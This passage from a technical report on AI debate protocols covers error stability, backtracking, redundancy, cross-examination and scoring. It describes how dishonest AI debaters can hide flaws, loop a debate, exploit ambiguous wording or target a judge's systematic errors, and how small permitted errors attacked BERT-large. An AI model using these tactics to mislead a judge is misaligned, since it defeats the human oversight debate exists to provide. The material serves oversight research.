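The first version of the paper, a June 2025 preprint, set a stricter requirement of stability below 1, which would mean that errors shrink from the subclaims to the claim. It also argued that honest provers could meet this requirement by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence, a technique that von Neumann had used to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

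In the preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability using conditional probabilities, which here means the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to the subclaims before it. In the July 2026 version, they acknowledge that this definition was a mistake and instead use marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true overall.

When errors are linked, it matters a lot whether the error limit applies to conditional or only to marginal probabilities. Take a majority vote over three true subclaims, and suppose the estimator may be off by 10% on each. If the limit applies to every conditional probability, the third subclaim has at most a 10% chance of being false even after the first two have turned out false. The errors then behave as if they were independent, and the majority fails at most 2.8% of the time, which would be a stability of 0.28. If the limit applies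 only to the marginal probabilities, the estimator can assign a 10% chance to all three failing together, or a 15% chance to two of the three failing (own arithmetic).

Under the corrected definition, ρ can't be below 1 for any aggregator whose answer depends on its subclaims, because the estimator can always make a whole block of them fail together. An honest prover can at best keep errors from growing. The correction also simplifies the protocol. In the 2025 version, rewards had to grow at each level by a factor of at least one divided by the largest error the protocol could ignore, so ignoring errors of 10% required a factor of at least 10. The growth factor is now ρ, and the protocol no longer needs a threshold below which errors count as negligible.

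Even before the correction, the majority vote depended on the evidence being independent, which nobody can establish just by asking the judge about each piece. A shared blind spot can make the majority wrong no matter how many votes there are. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note, works through this problem in detail.

### Are real arguments stable?

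Barnes objected that the 2025 definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as one whose conclusion needs several claims to be true, or a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows these arguments, but it gives them a stability equal to the number of steps in each split, and so the smallest rewards. Many good arguments have this form, including honest ones from the physics debates. If a conclusion depends on 60 true claims and an estimator gives each a 1% chance of being false, it can give the conclusion a 60% chance of being false, compared with 45% if the errors were independent (own arithmetic).

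Barnes also said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the post in which she and Christiano described obfuscated arguments. She thought a protocol could always be made sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was distinguishing long, fragile honest arguments, such as the proof that N isn't prime, from dishonest ones that look the same. She would like a protocol that recognises when debaters understand a subject well enough to spot a false step quickly, which prover-estimator debate doesn't try to do.

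Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that a lack of stability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The soundness half of the theorem holds for any decomposition, so a liar gains nothing from a fragile argument. They accept that mathematical proofs are unstable, but say that when people draw conclusions from noisy evidence, they have good reason to distrust an argument that fails if one small thing is wrong. For mathematics, they suggest using Lean instead of a debate. Lean is a good answer for formal proofs, but it doesn't cover long chains of reasoning in law, engineering or physics that nobody knows how to formalise.

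Soundness rules out a high reward for lying, which is weaker than ensuring a true answer. Suppose the designers set the growth factor at 1.5, and the only honest argument for a true claim is a 20-level halving argument with a stability of 2. The estimator can deny the claim and split its doubt evenly at each level, so that its error at the bottom is one in a million. The truthful prover then earns about 0.000001, compared with the 0.0002 it could have counted on with a stable argument (own arithmetic). A lie would also earn almost nothing. Training would therefore give the prover no reason to lie about such a question and almost no reason to tell the truth, so its answer would depend on what it had learned elsewhere. The developers could at least tell from the low reward that the debate hadn't established anything.

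How much usefulness the protocol loses depends on how often true answers have a stable argument, and there is little evidence on this. Barnes thought that true answers without one were easy to find but might be rare. She gave the example of a system that has learned to translate a language without parallel texts, which may translate a sentence correctly without having an argument that a person could follow. She also thought that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and might have made more stable arguments by drawing on independent lines of evidence.

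Pfau suggested a way to look for such arguments. Debaters would argue to a judge over whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a certain other theorem. Only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a correct but unusual proof, so the honest one would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence that a proof is natural would look like.

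Rewriting an argument to make it stable doesn't always help. Irving noted that algebraic methods can turn any computation into a much larger set of related claims, so that one false claim conflicts with many others. This provides a lot of independent evidence, which could be used to make the argument stable. But an AI system that can answer the original subclaims may be unable to answer the new ones, and the completeness half of the theorem applies only if the prover can answer each one correctly. A useful argument therefore has to be stable, short enough to explore and made of claims that the prover can answer.

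## The case for letting a debate go back after a wrong turn

Prover-estimator debate limits the harm that small errors can do. Another option is to let the players undo their errors. Suppose again that the defender's account of the million-step program goes wrong at step 700,000 and the challenger disputes the first half by mistake. The defender then correctly states what the memory contains at step 262,144. The challenger compares this with its own run, finds that both quarters are correct, and realises that it chose the wrong half. Under the usual rules it can't switch to the other half, because the players never return to a claim they have left.

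Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in searches where some of the answers are wrong. If the search can go back, the errors need not make it much longer.

### Searching with unreliable answers

Binary search finds the place of a new number X in a sorted list by comparing X with the middle item, discarding half of the list, and repeating this. A list of about a million items takes 20 comparisons, and one wrong answer sends the search to the wrong place. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, assumed that each comparison gives the right answer with at least some fixed probability above one half, independently of the others. Their algorithm works as follows:

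1. The search starts with the whole list as its current range.
2. It compares X with both ends of the current range. If either answer puts X outside, the search goes back to the larger range it came from.
3. Otherwise, it compares X with the middle item and moves to the half that the answer indicates.
4. Once the range is too small to split, the search keeps repeating the check in step 2. A counter goes up by one after each success and down by one after each failure. The search goes back up only if a check fails when the counter is at zero.
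5. After a fixed number of moves, the search stops and gives its current range as the answer.

When a check fails, the error may be in the check itself, but the algorithm always attributes the error to an earlier move. This does little harm, because a false alarm adds only two moves, one back and one forward again.

From any position, exactly one move brings the search closer to the right place. If the search makes this move 90% of the time and otherwise moves one level farther away, it gets closer by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 levels per move on average. Reaching a depth of 20 therefore takes 20/0.8 = 25 moves on average. After 32 moves, the search is in the right place 96% of the time, and after 36 moves, 99%. A search that couldn't go back would need to make 20 correct moves in a row, which would happen only 12% of the time (own arithmetic).

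Feige and colleagues prove that searching a list of N items with failure probability at most Q requires on the order of log(N/Q) comparisons. This equals log N + log(1/Q), so greater reliability adds to the length of the search instead of multiplying it. The obvious alternative, asking every question several times and taking the majority answer, requires on the order of d log(d/Q) comparisons for a search of depth d, because the chance of error at each level has to shrink as the search gets deeper.

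This difference hardly matters at moderate depths. A move can take three comparisons, so each comparison has to be right about 96.5% of the time for 90% of moves to be right. At that accuracy, asking every question five times also gives a 99% success rate at 20 levels, using 100 comparisons, while going back uses up to 108. At 1,000 levels, repetition needs about 9,000 comparisons and going back about 4,000 (own arithmetic).

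Some tasks don't allow this reduction. Deciding whether an even or odd number of N inputs are 1 takes N questions when the answers are reliable, but Feige and colleagues show that it takes on the order of N log(N/Q) when they are unreliable. Debate has the easier task of finding a single flaw.

### When answers are barely better than chance

If 40% of moves are wrong, the search takes 100 moves on average to reach a depth of 20, and if half are wrong, it makes no progress on average (own arithmetic). In *Noisy binary search and its applications*, Karp and Kleinberg (2007) studied how many more comparisons a search needs as answers get closer to chance. In one example, a tennis club ranks a new player by arranging matches. A match against a much weaker player is informative, but the result is almost a coin toss when the two players have similar ability.

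Karp and Kleinberg's algorithm can also return to an earlier comparison when it finds evidence of a wrong turn. If every answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + g, the algorithm needs on the order of (log n)/g² answers for n items, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Halving the margin g therefore quadruples the number of answers needed.

Information theory gives a more exact figure. An answer that is wrong with probability p provides 1 − H(p) bits of information, where

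H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

Finding one item among n takes log2 n bits of information, so the search needs roughly (log2 n)/(1 − H(p)) answers, where p is the error rate and H is the binary entropy function, as *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) explains. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a matching lower bound for searches that rarely fail. For 20 levels (log2 n = 20), the formula gives about 38 answers at an error rate of 10%, 690 at 40% and 69,000 at 49% (own calculation).

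Algorithms that go back need more answers than this minimum. *The Bayesian Learner is Optimal for Noisy Binary Search* criticises the 1994 method for its large constants. In 1974, Burnashev and Zigangirov had instead kept a probability for every possible position, asked about a point that divided the total probability roughly in half, and updated the probabilities after each answer. Ben Or and Hassidim, in *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning*, brought this approach to within a very small additive term of the optimum. A challenger could use this approach by keeping a probability for every part of an argument, but only if the argument is small enough to track in full.

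### Going back in a debate

In a debate about a false claim, the challenger is searching for a false leaf. The check in step 2 corresponds to asking whether the current claim is false. If the challenger concludes that it is true, they return to the previous claim and choose again.

Under one possible set of rules, only the challenger can go back, the total number of moves is fixed, and the defender wins if the moves run out. The challenger would use any spare moves at the bottom to recheck the leaf before submitting it, so that the judge has to answer only one question. If 5% of moves are wrong, a challenger allowed 28 moves in a 20-level debate would end at the false leaf 99% of the time, compared with 36% if it couldn't go back (own arithmetic).

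A dishonest challenger gains little from these rules. If the top claim is true and the defender makes no mistakes, going back to try other branches only uses up moves. If the defender commits to a false subclaim at 1% of splits, the extra moves raise the challenger's chance of finding one from 18% to at most 21% (own arithmetic).

Going back also helps against a defender who looks for confusing splits. The bounds of Feige and colleagues still hold if an adversary chooses how reliable each answer is, as long as every answer is correct with at least the fixed probability. An error rate of 11% would let a liar win most ordinary 20-level debates. At the same rate, a challenger who can go back needs only about 26 moves on average to reach the flaw (own arithmetic).

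Wider splits make the search harder. *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* (2018) covers searches with several branches at each point, where each question is about which side of one link the target is on. In a debate, the question would be whether the flaw is inside one subclaim. The paper's bound on the number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of links at a point. When answers are close to chance, its method first repeats each question until the error rate is well below one divided by the number of links at a point. Splitting a claim into 32 parts therefore reduces the number of levels but requires more questions at each split.

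The defender might also want to go back, for example after miscopying a digit of the midpoint state. Because the defender commits to a split before the challenger chooses, it would have to withdraw the whole split and make a new one, and the challenger would choose again. With one withdrawal allowed, a defender who makes a mistake at 1% of splits and notices each mistake immediately would lose about 2% of 20-level debates about true claims, down from 18% with no withdrawals (own arithmetic).

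However, a liar could misuse withdrawals. Whenever the challenger found the false half, the liar could withdraw the midpoint and replace it with one that moved the error to the other half. The liar could add about 20 levels each time (own arithmetic) by withdrawing the first midpoint when the debate was almost over. Without a limit on withdrawals, the debate might never end.

### Loops and recursion payments

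Barnes and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried going back in debates between people. They wanted debaters to question earlier versions of their opponents, who wouldn't know how the debate had gone since. This is easy with copies of an AI system but not with people. Instead, a debater who got an unexpected answer to a question about an earlier round could return the debate to that round. The opponent then confirmed the answer, and they replayed the debate from there.

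A debater who expected to lose could use this rule to keep the debate from advancing. Barnes and colleagues therefore relied on debaters' good faith, which they thought acceptable when people were only standing in for AI systems. They also proposed an untested alternative with teams of two. One teammate would answer the question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate, and a debater could win by showing that the opponent's answer had changed to suit later events.

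A debate can also loop when the debaters have no right to go back. If the rules let a randomly chosen debater decide where the debate continues, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question. Barnes and Christiano describe how this can prevent a debate from reaching a claim that the judge understands. If each loop keeps the debate at the same level, an honest debater who controls half of the rounds needs 40 rounds on average to go down 20 levels. If each loop moves the debate back up one level, the debate makes no progress on average (own arithmetic).

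The 2020 protocol deals with this through recursion payments. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate continues. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater chooses. If both would, the protocol picks one of them at random to choose.

The payments work best if the judge trusts a disputed claim only when its argument ends in something the judge can check. An honest debater with such an argument can afford to pay because it will win the debate. A debater with a circular argument can pay repeatedly without ever reaching a winning claim. The honest debater doesn't have to pay to follow the circle, because giving a different answer is enough to dispute the circular claim.

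A larger penalty for each choice deters liars from looping but also takes more from honest debaters. Suppose a win is worth 1 and each choice carries a penalty of 0.01. An honest debater who makes every choice in a 20-level debate loses 0.20, and a liar who loops 100 times loses as much as a win is worth. In a 1,000-level debate, the honest debater would lose 10, or 10 times the value of a win. The penalty therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of levels, so a liar loses less with each loop (own arithmetic). The same kind of penalty could discourage unnecessary withdrawals.

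### When going back doesn't help

In the dispute about the prime factors of N, looking more closely at the range the challenger picked doesn't reveal whether it contains a factor, so the challenger has no reason to go back until the judge tests a single candidate by division. The challenger can then only try one candidate after another. In a tree with 20 levels, this takes about half a million tests on average, and for a number the size of RSA-2048 it is impossible (own arithmetic). Going back lets a challenger that is usually right correct its mistakes, but it doesn't help one that can only guess where a hidden flaw is.

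Even a small advantage over guessing would change this. A challenger who is right 51% of the time could in principle find the flaw among a million leaves with about 69,000 independent answers (own arithmetic).

These answers have to be independent even when the search repeats a question. Gu, Li and Xu (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*. Suppose a challenger always gives the same wrong answer at a fixed 5% of splits and is always right at the others. It catches a false claim only if the path to the flaw has no bad splits, which is true of 36% of 20-level paths (own arithmetic). If it goes back to a bad split and asks the same question, it makes the same wrong choice, so extra moves don't raise the 36%.

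A challenger with a memory can do better, because once it has found that the first half is true, it can choose the second half without asking the old question again. This works if its errors in choosing a half are independent of its errors in recognising that the half is true. A challenger that misunderstands one of the program's instructions might get both wrong for the same reason.

Interactive coding is a related method that corrects errors in transmission. In the 1990s, Schulman showed that two parties can hold a long conversation over a noisy line with only a constant factor more communication than over a perfect one. They encode their messages so that they can detect when their records of the conversation have diverged, and then continue from the last point of agreement. The method would help if a debater's correct midpoint state were garbled on its way to the opponent. It wouldn't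 help if the debater had computed the wrong state, because the code would transmit that state accurately.

### Disputes over machine-learning computations

Some working systems already let a customer check whether a computer owned by someone else really ran the agreed neural network. They settle disputes by narrowing them down to a single step, as in the halving game. They make each choice so reliable that a wrong turn is unlikely, and they don't go back.

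The main difficulty is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010 (own arithmetic). Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so two computers can run the same program faithfully and still get different results at almost every step.

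*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes these differences by fixing the order of the operations. Two or more providers run the same program. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where their records differ, and then the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee compares short codes computed from the records, so a single differing digit is enough to show where the records diverge. The referee then repeats only the disputed operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. If at least one provider is honest, the referee accepts the correct result.

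Fixing the order slows the computation. Training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on one type of processor and 374% longer on an older type. The system also requires each provider to run the program on a single processor, although large models usually need many.

*TAO* (Yao et al., 2025) tolerates rounding differences instead. The provider divides the disputed part of the network into several pieces, and the challenger picks the first whose output differs from its own by more than a set limit. They repeat this until one operation is left. By then, both sides agree on its inputs, so the final test covers only the rounding error from that operation, not the error accumulated before it.

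Yao and colleagues set the limits by running models on four types of processor, measuring how much the results of each operation differed, and multiplying the differences by three. The average differences stayed roughly the same from the first operations to the last. In tests with 1,000 inputs, the system never raised a dispute against an honest provider.

The researchers also tried to change a model's final answer by adding many small errors, each within the permitted limit. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, even after the researchers made them three times looser. Some attacks succeeded against the much looser limits from a worst-case mathematical analysis. Under these looser limits, 59% of attacks on BERT-large, a language model, worked when the target was an answer the model had nearly chosen. A limit on the error at each step therefore prevents a wrong result only if it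 is tight enough. The measured limits could be tight because the researchers could measure how much honest computations differ. For claims in ordinary language, there is no comparable way to measure how much two honest answers can differ.

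## The case for several lines of argument inside one tree

Going back helps a player who notices a wrong turn. A defender can also prepare for mistakes that nobody notices by giving several separate arguments for the same claim. The claim then stands if most of them hold. A historian who dates a charter from its handwriting, its seal and the people it names can be wrong about one of the three and still have the right date. In the 1950s, von Neumann worked out how far this kind of redundancy can control errors in machines built from unreliable parts. His results carry over to argument trees if the arguments fail independently.

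### Errors that shrink from level to level

Suppose someone evaluates a tree of true claims and wrongly rejects each leaf 10% of the time, independently of the others. If every claim needs both of its subclaims, it is rejected whenever either one is, so the error rate rises to 19% after one level and 34% after two. If every claim instead rests on a majority of three subclaims, it is rejected only when at least two of them are. Each level then turns an error rate of η into 3η² − 2η³, which reduces 10% to 2.8% after one level and 0.23% after two (own arithmetic).

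An argument can't consist of majority votes alone, because at some point it has to combine different facts. If levels that combine two facts alternate with levels that take a majority of three, a 10% error rate rises to 19% and then falls to 9.5%. Over many levels, errors shrink only if the error rate at the leaves is below about 11%, and above that they grow despite the votes (own arithmetic).

The step that combines the subclaims can also go wrong. Von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics*, assumed that every component of a machine gives the wrong output with some probability ε. In one of his examples, a memory element keeps passing on a stored bit. In each cycle, the probability that the bit is still right moves closer to one half, and its distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Two debaters with equal error rates follow the same equation. Von Neumann worried less that the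 output would be wrong than that it would become irrelevant, because after enough cycles it hardly depends on what the machine originally stored.

A majority vote counteracts this. If its three inputs are each wrong with probability η and the voting component itself fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When ε is 5%, the error settles at 5.9% however many levels of voting follow. Without votes, the memory element would be wrong 44% of the time after 20 cycles (my calculation). If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts towards 50% wherever it starts, because the vote adds more noise than it removes.

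Von Neumann could prove much less for general computations. His construction alternates between components that compute and components that vote. A computing component can pass on the errors of all three of its inputs, and the voting components have to compensate for that. His proof therefore requires ε to be below 0.73%, and keeping the final error at 2% requires components that fail only 0.41% of the time.

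### How much noise a formula can bear

Later researchers found the exact noise limits for formulas, which are circuits where each gate passes its output to only one other gate, giving them the same shape as an argument tree. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, Hajek and Weller (1991) proved that formulas built from three-input gates can compute every yes-or-no function with an error rate bounded below one half if, and only if, each gate's error rate is below 1/6.

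The impossibility proof is based on how much information about a single input reaches the output. If an answer depends on more than 3^(L−1) inputs, some input must pass through at least L gates. Hajek and Weller show that when ε is at least 1/6, no gate preserves information about that input better than a majority vote, and even with majority votes the information fades. Suppose the answer depends on a million inputs and each gate fails 20% of the time. Some input must pass through at least 13 gates, so for some combination of inputs the formula is wrong at least 44% of the time (own arithmetic).

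Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to every odd number of inputs k. The limit is

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C),

where C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 things out of k − 1. For gates with two inputs, Evans and Pippenger (1998), in their paper of the same title as Hajek and Weller's, found a limit of about 8.9%. Their formulas use only NAND gates, which output 0 when both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise.

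| Inputs per gate | Highest error rate per gate |
|---|---|
| 2 (NAND) | 8.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 27.1% |
| 101 | 43.8% |

The last three values are this report's own calculations from the formula. Wider votes tolerate more noise, but the limit approaches one half slowly.

These limits assume that every gate fails with exactly the stated probability, which Hajek and Weller call being "reliably unreliable". If designers know only an upper bound on the failure rate, the best guarantee Hajek and Weller cite for three-input gates holds for bounds up to 8.4%. That figure is more relevant to debate, since nobody knows a debater's error rate exactly.

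Redundancy also makes the tree larger. Von Neumann's construction roughly triples the number of components for each level of the original, so 20 levels multiply it by about 3.5 billion (own arithmetic). He called this impractical. Circuits can do better than formulas because one gate can serve several others. Kalai, Lewko and Rao report in *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* that a circuit of s gates can tolerate a constant noise rate if it is enlarged to a size proportional to s log s, and that in general no smaller size is enough.

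Correction requires a smaller increase in depth. Pippenger (1988) showed in *Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise* that noisy formulas sometimes have to be deeper than noiseless ones. Hajek and Weller calculate that, at a failure rate of 0.1%, using about 31% of all levels for correction is enough. The best lower bound shows only that some functions need at least 0.2%, so the share actually required may be far smaller.

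### Voting when a debate follows one path

Von Neumann's machines evaluate every copy of a computation, whereas a recursive debate follows one path. A debate could still use a majority of three arguments while following only one of them. The defender writes out all three and names two as sound, and the challenger attacks one of those two. If at least two arguments are sound, the defender can name a sound pair. Otherwise, every pair contains an unsound argument for the challenger to attack.

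These rules help only if the defender can tell which of its own arguments are bad. Suppose each of the three arguments independently has a 10% chance of containing a mistake. A defender that finds its mistakes before naming a pair is stuck only when at least two arguments are bad, which happens 2.8% of the time. A defender that can't find them names a pair with at least one bad argument 19% of the time, so it would do better to offer a single argument, which has only a 10% chance of being bad (own arithmetic).

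To correct mistakes that nobody notices, the debate has to follow all three arguments to the bottom and count the verdicts. This also protects against a challenger's wrong choices, but the number of paths triples with every vote. If a challenger disputes the wrong subclaim at 5% of levels and the liar makes no mistakes, a single 20-level debate catches the false claim 36% of the time. Holding the whole debate three times and taking the majority verdict lowers this to 29%, because a majority vote makes the more likely outcome, here missing the false claim, even more likely.

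Votes lower in the tree work better because they correct errors before too many build up. With a vote after every five levels, the debate follows 81 paths and catches 47% of false claims. With a vote after every two levels, it catches 93% but follows 59,049 paths (own arithmetic). Letting the same challenger go back catches 99% with 28 moves. Voting is therefore a poor remedy for wrong turns that a player would soon recognise, and the extra paths are justified only for errors that stay hidden.

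### Building the tree so that wrong choices do less harm

Kalai and colleagues study an error that resembles a debater's wrong choice more closely than von Neumann's does. In a short-circuit error, a gate outputs the value of one of its inputs instead of combining them. For example, an AND gate with one true and one false input should output "false", but a short circuit can make it output "true". A challenger who disputes the true half of a false claim causes the same error. If both halves are false, the challenger can dispute either one without harm, just as a short-circuited AND gate with two false inputs still correctly outputs "false".

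Their method relies on a link that Karchmer and Wigderson found between formulas and conversations. Alice holds an input for which the formula is false, and Omar holds one for which it is true. They work down the formula like the players in a debate over a circuit, with Alice choosing the branch at AND gates and Omar at OR gates, until they reach a bit on which their inputs differ.

A conversation can survive errors if the speakers repeat themselves in the right way. The simplest example is the formula "x and y". Kalai and colleagues replace its single AND gate with a deep tree of AND gates. They put x at the end of every path that goes left most of the time, and y at the end of every other path. In a debate, the challenger would name the disputed half several times, and the half named most often would count.

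By their general theorem, a formula with d levels of two-way gates has an equivalent with three-way gates and 2d + 6e levels. The new formula still gives the right answer if errors corrupt up to e of the AND gates and e of the OR gates on every path, even if an adversary places the errors. In a debate over this formula, each player could make e wrong choices at the worst possible moments and still win with a true position, provided it plays well from wherever those mistakes leave it. For d = 20 and e = 10, the debate has 100 levels. A player with a 5% chance of erring at each level makes more than ten mistakes only about 1% of the time (own arithmetic).

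The new tree is enormous, but its size matters less in a debate than in a machine because the players still follow one path. The theorem is harder to apply to the halving game, where the defender chooses among all possible midpoint states and a state of 1,000 bits counts as 1,000 two-way choices. The method also doesn't work for a challenger who has to guess, because such a challenger errs at about half of the splits and the construction tolerates errors at no more than one sixth of the gates on a path.

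### When the lines share a flaw

Von Neumann assumed in his calculations that failures were independent, although he wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let them depend on each other. He also gave a bound that holds without independence. If each input of a majority component is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η. This is larger than η, so the bound allows errors to grow at every level.

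Without independence, no other way of combining subclaims can guarantee a smaller error either, because the subclaims may all fail on the same questions. A level can then at best keep the error constant (own arithmetic), just as the stability ρ can't be below 1.

Real arguments probably lie between the two extremes. Suppose three lines of argument are each wrong 10% of the time and all fail together on 5% of questions, while their remaining errors are independent. A majority vote then lowers the error to 5.8%, compared with 2.8% if all their errors were independent. Even with 101 such lines, the error would be 5% (own arithmetic).

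Von Neumann had to deal with shared errors even inside his own machines. In one design, a bundle of many wires carries each message, and every wire splits into three before the next vote. The three ends of one wire always carry the same signal, so a vote among them would correct nothing. He therefore shuffled the wires so that each vote combined signals from different sources.

Nobody has an equivalent shuffle for arguments. The historian may have dated the handwriting, the seal and the names from the same faulty catalogue. A defender that misunderstands one of the program's instructions will make the same mistake whether it splits the million-step run in the middle, after a third, or into ten parts. A check that draws on different facts would be more independent. For example, if the program moves money between accounts, one could check the total, which should be the same at the end as at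 the start.

Developers could use questions with known answers to measure how often two lines of argument from the same model fail together. If each line fails on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both should fail on about 1%. If both fail on 5%, about half of each line's errors are shared. Developers would miss this overlap if they measured each line's error rate separately.

A dishonest defender makes matters worse because it chooses the lines of argument itself. If each of three arguments has one flaw hidden among a million leaves, a challenger that guesses refutes a given one about once in a million debates, and two of the three about once in 300 billion. If refuting one argument were enough to defeat the claim, the challenger would win about three in a million debates (own arithmetic). But an honest defender would then lose whenever any of its three arguments contained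 a mistake, so the extra arguments would hurt its chances.

### Checking answers against each other

A debater can look for contradictions between an opponent's answers instead of counting how many arguments support a claim. Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination for this purpose after dishonest debaters had exploited ambiguous wording. For example, a liar might say early on that a bridge was "safe". The liar could later explain that this meant the bridge met the legal standard or that it could carry the traffic, depending on whether the debate reached the building regulations or the weight of the traffic.

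The opponent can ask a copy of the debater, saved when it made a statement, what that statement meant. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has followed, so a liar must either settle all the details in advance, which gives the honest debater a fixed position to attack, or give inconsistent answers, which the honest debater can quote to the judge.

According to Barnes and Christiano, cross-examination extends what debate can decide under perfect play from PSPACE to NEXP. This larger class contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The saved copy acts as a written solution too long to print. The opponent can ask about any line, and the copy has to answer without knowing what the opponent hopes to prove. Like the PSPACE result, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

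Cross-examination can make an honest slip look like a lie. If a saved copy of a debater answers 1% of questions wrongly at random, an opponent who asks 100 questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Asking three copies each question and taking the majority answer lowers this to 3% (own arithmetic). But if the debater misunderstands something, all of its copies will probably share the misunderstanding and give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

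Consistency also matters when debaters give probabilities. Barnes and Christiano describe a liar whose argument depends on two claims, A and B. The honest debater knows that they can't both be true but not which one is false. If it gives each a probability of 50%, a judge who treats the claims as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. Under the rules, each answer must therefore take the opponent's earlier answers into account. The honest debater can say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance if A is true.

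A debate could also test the same claim in two branches. This is unnecessary in the halving game, because the defender states each midpoint once for both halves. But in an ordinary-language argument, the same assumption can appear in distant parts, and a challenger could ask separate copies of the defender about each appearance.

None of these checks exposes a well-hidden flaw. A liar who claims that N has no prime factor in any of a thousand ranges gives a thousand answers that agree with each other. The answers conflict only with the fact that N has a factor, and the challenger would have to find a range that contains one to show which answer is wrong.

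Random checks can also protect a judge who reads very little of a debate. In the 1990s, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor studied probabilistically checkable debate systems, in which the judge reads a few randomly chosen bits of what the players write. They proved that a constant number of bits is enough for every problem in PSPACE, with a small chance of a wrong verdict. Their result covers errors from reading only a sample, but it assumes that the player with the true position plays perfectly, so it does not protect against that player's mistakes.

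### Does error correction use up the power of debate?

In the original theory, each extra round allows the judge to settle harder questions. Demski, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, argues that the extra rounds may instead be needed to correct errors. The theory assumes a judge with limited time who never makes a mistake, but real people can be fooled by a good speech. One round may then produce the most persuasive statement rather than the truest one, and the later rounds are used to expose it. In Demski's words, "the pspace capabilities of debate are eaten up by error correction", which leaves roughly NP, the problems whose solutions a judge can check directly.

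Demski gives the example of a person who wants the shortest route through a set of cities. The person could easily check a proposed route's length by adding up the distances, but instead approves any route that an AI system describes as "peaceful". A second system can point out the mistake, and the person then adds up the distances. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a refutation like this, which people will accept once they hear it. A misleading refutation would need its own refutation, and so on.

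In the comments, Rohin Shah replied that he uses the comparison with PSPACE to get a sense of how much debate could add to a person's abilities, and that it was never meant to describe fallible judges. He suggested that the judge should always ask for the best refutation of an argument before accepting it. He also argued that honesty should win even in a zero-sum game. If a true answer has a finite tree of checkable claims and the opponent has to dispute one of them, every round brings the debate closer to a leaf, where the honest player wins.

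Demski objected that the opponent might not dispute any of them. Suppose the honest player explains why 2 + 2 = 4. The liar could answer that 2 + 3 = 6, so 2 + 2 must be one less, or 5. If the debate then follows the liar's argument, the liar can keep adding such steps and never reach a claim that the judge can check. Shah preferred rules that force each player to respond to the other's claims. He said that if liars still steered debates into their own arguments, the debate could explore both players' arguments in parallel, which would take twice as much work.

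They also disagreed about scoring. Demski proposed giving a player one point for a convincing refutation and taking two points from the player it refutes. A player who has lost an honest argument would then do better to concede than to try a misleading reply, unless the reply had less than a 50% chance of being refuted. Shah pointed out that the same penalty could deter an honest player who feared a misleading reply from answering the first lie. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem and later conceded that the rule would help only under rather strange assumptions. He also accepted that no scoring rule can single out honesty if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing refutation.

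The results on noisy formulas suggest that if errors are independent and rare enough, correcting them takes only a limited share of the levels. In the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, correction multiplies the depth by a constant factor, so a debate of polynomial depth would still have polynomial depth. However, the time needed to build the new formula grows with the size of the old one, which can be exponential for problems in PSPACE, so the theorem doesn't directly provide a debate that a judge could follow. The person who approves every "peaceful" route also isn't making independent errors. They would give the same approval if asked again, so only a counterargument can help.

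One of the people behind the 2020 debate rules raised a different objection to Demski's view. If the judge can't trust undisputed claims, a large argument is useless, because a few false claims are enough to invalidate it. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, a tree of 1,000 claims has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of being entirely true (own arithmetic). The same person added that cross-examination could remove the limit on depth, since each debater would commit to a whole tree and the other would point to its weakest claim. But if the debaters have limited computing power, obfuscated arguments would probably restrict the method to problems in NP.

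Demski replied that his argument was meant only for questions with short explanations, and suggested reaching harder ones in stages. Developers would first train debaters until their statements usually survived an immediate refutation. They would then freeze this system and let the judge consult it while training the next one. With this help, the judge could check more complicated statements, so the next debaters could be trusted on a wider range of questions. The debaters would use the rounds within each stage to correct errors, and the gain in power would come from moving from one stage to the next. Demski doesn't claim to know how to train even the first stage reliably.

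## Does it matter whether the judge's errors are random or systematic?

A judge's random mistakes shrink the payoff gap only once per debate, no matter how deep the argument tree is. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a debater can learn where they occur and steer the debate toward them. The optimistic case assumes that the judge's errors are random, and much of the disagreement about depth is about whether this is true of human judges.

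### Fresh and fixed errors

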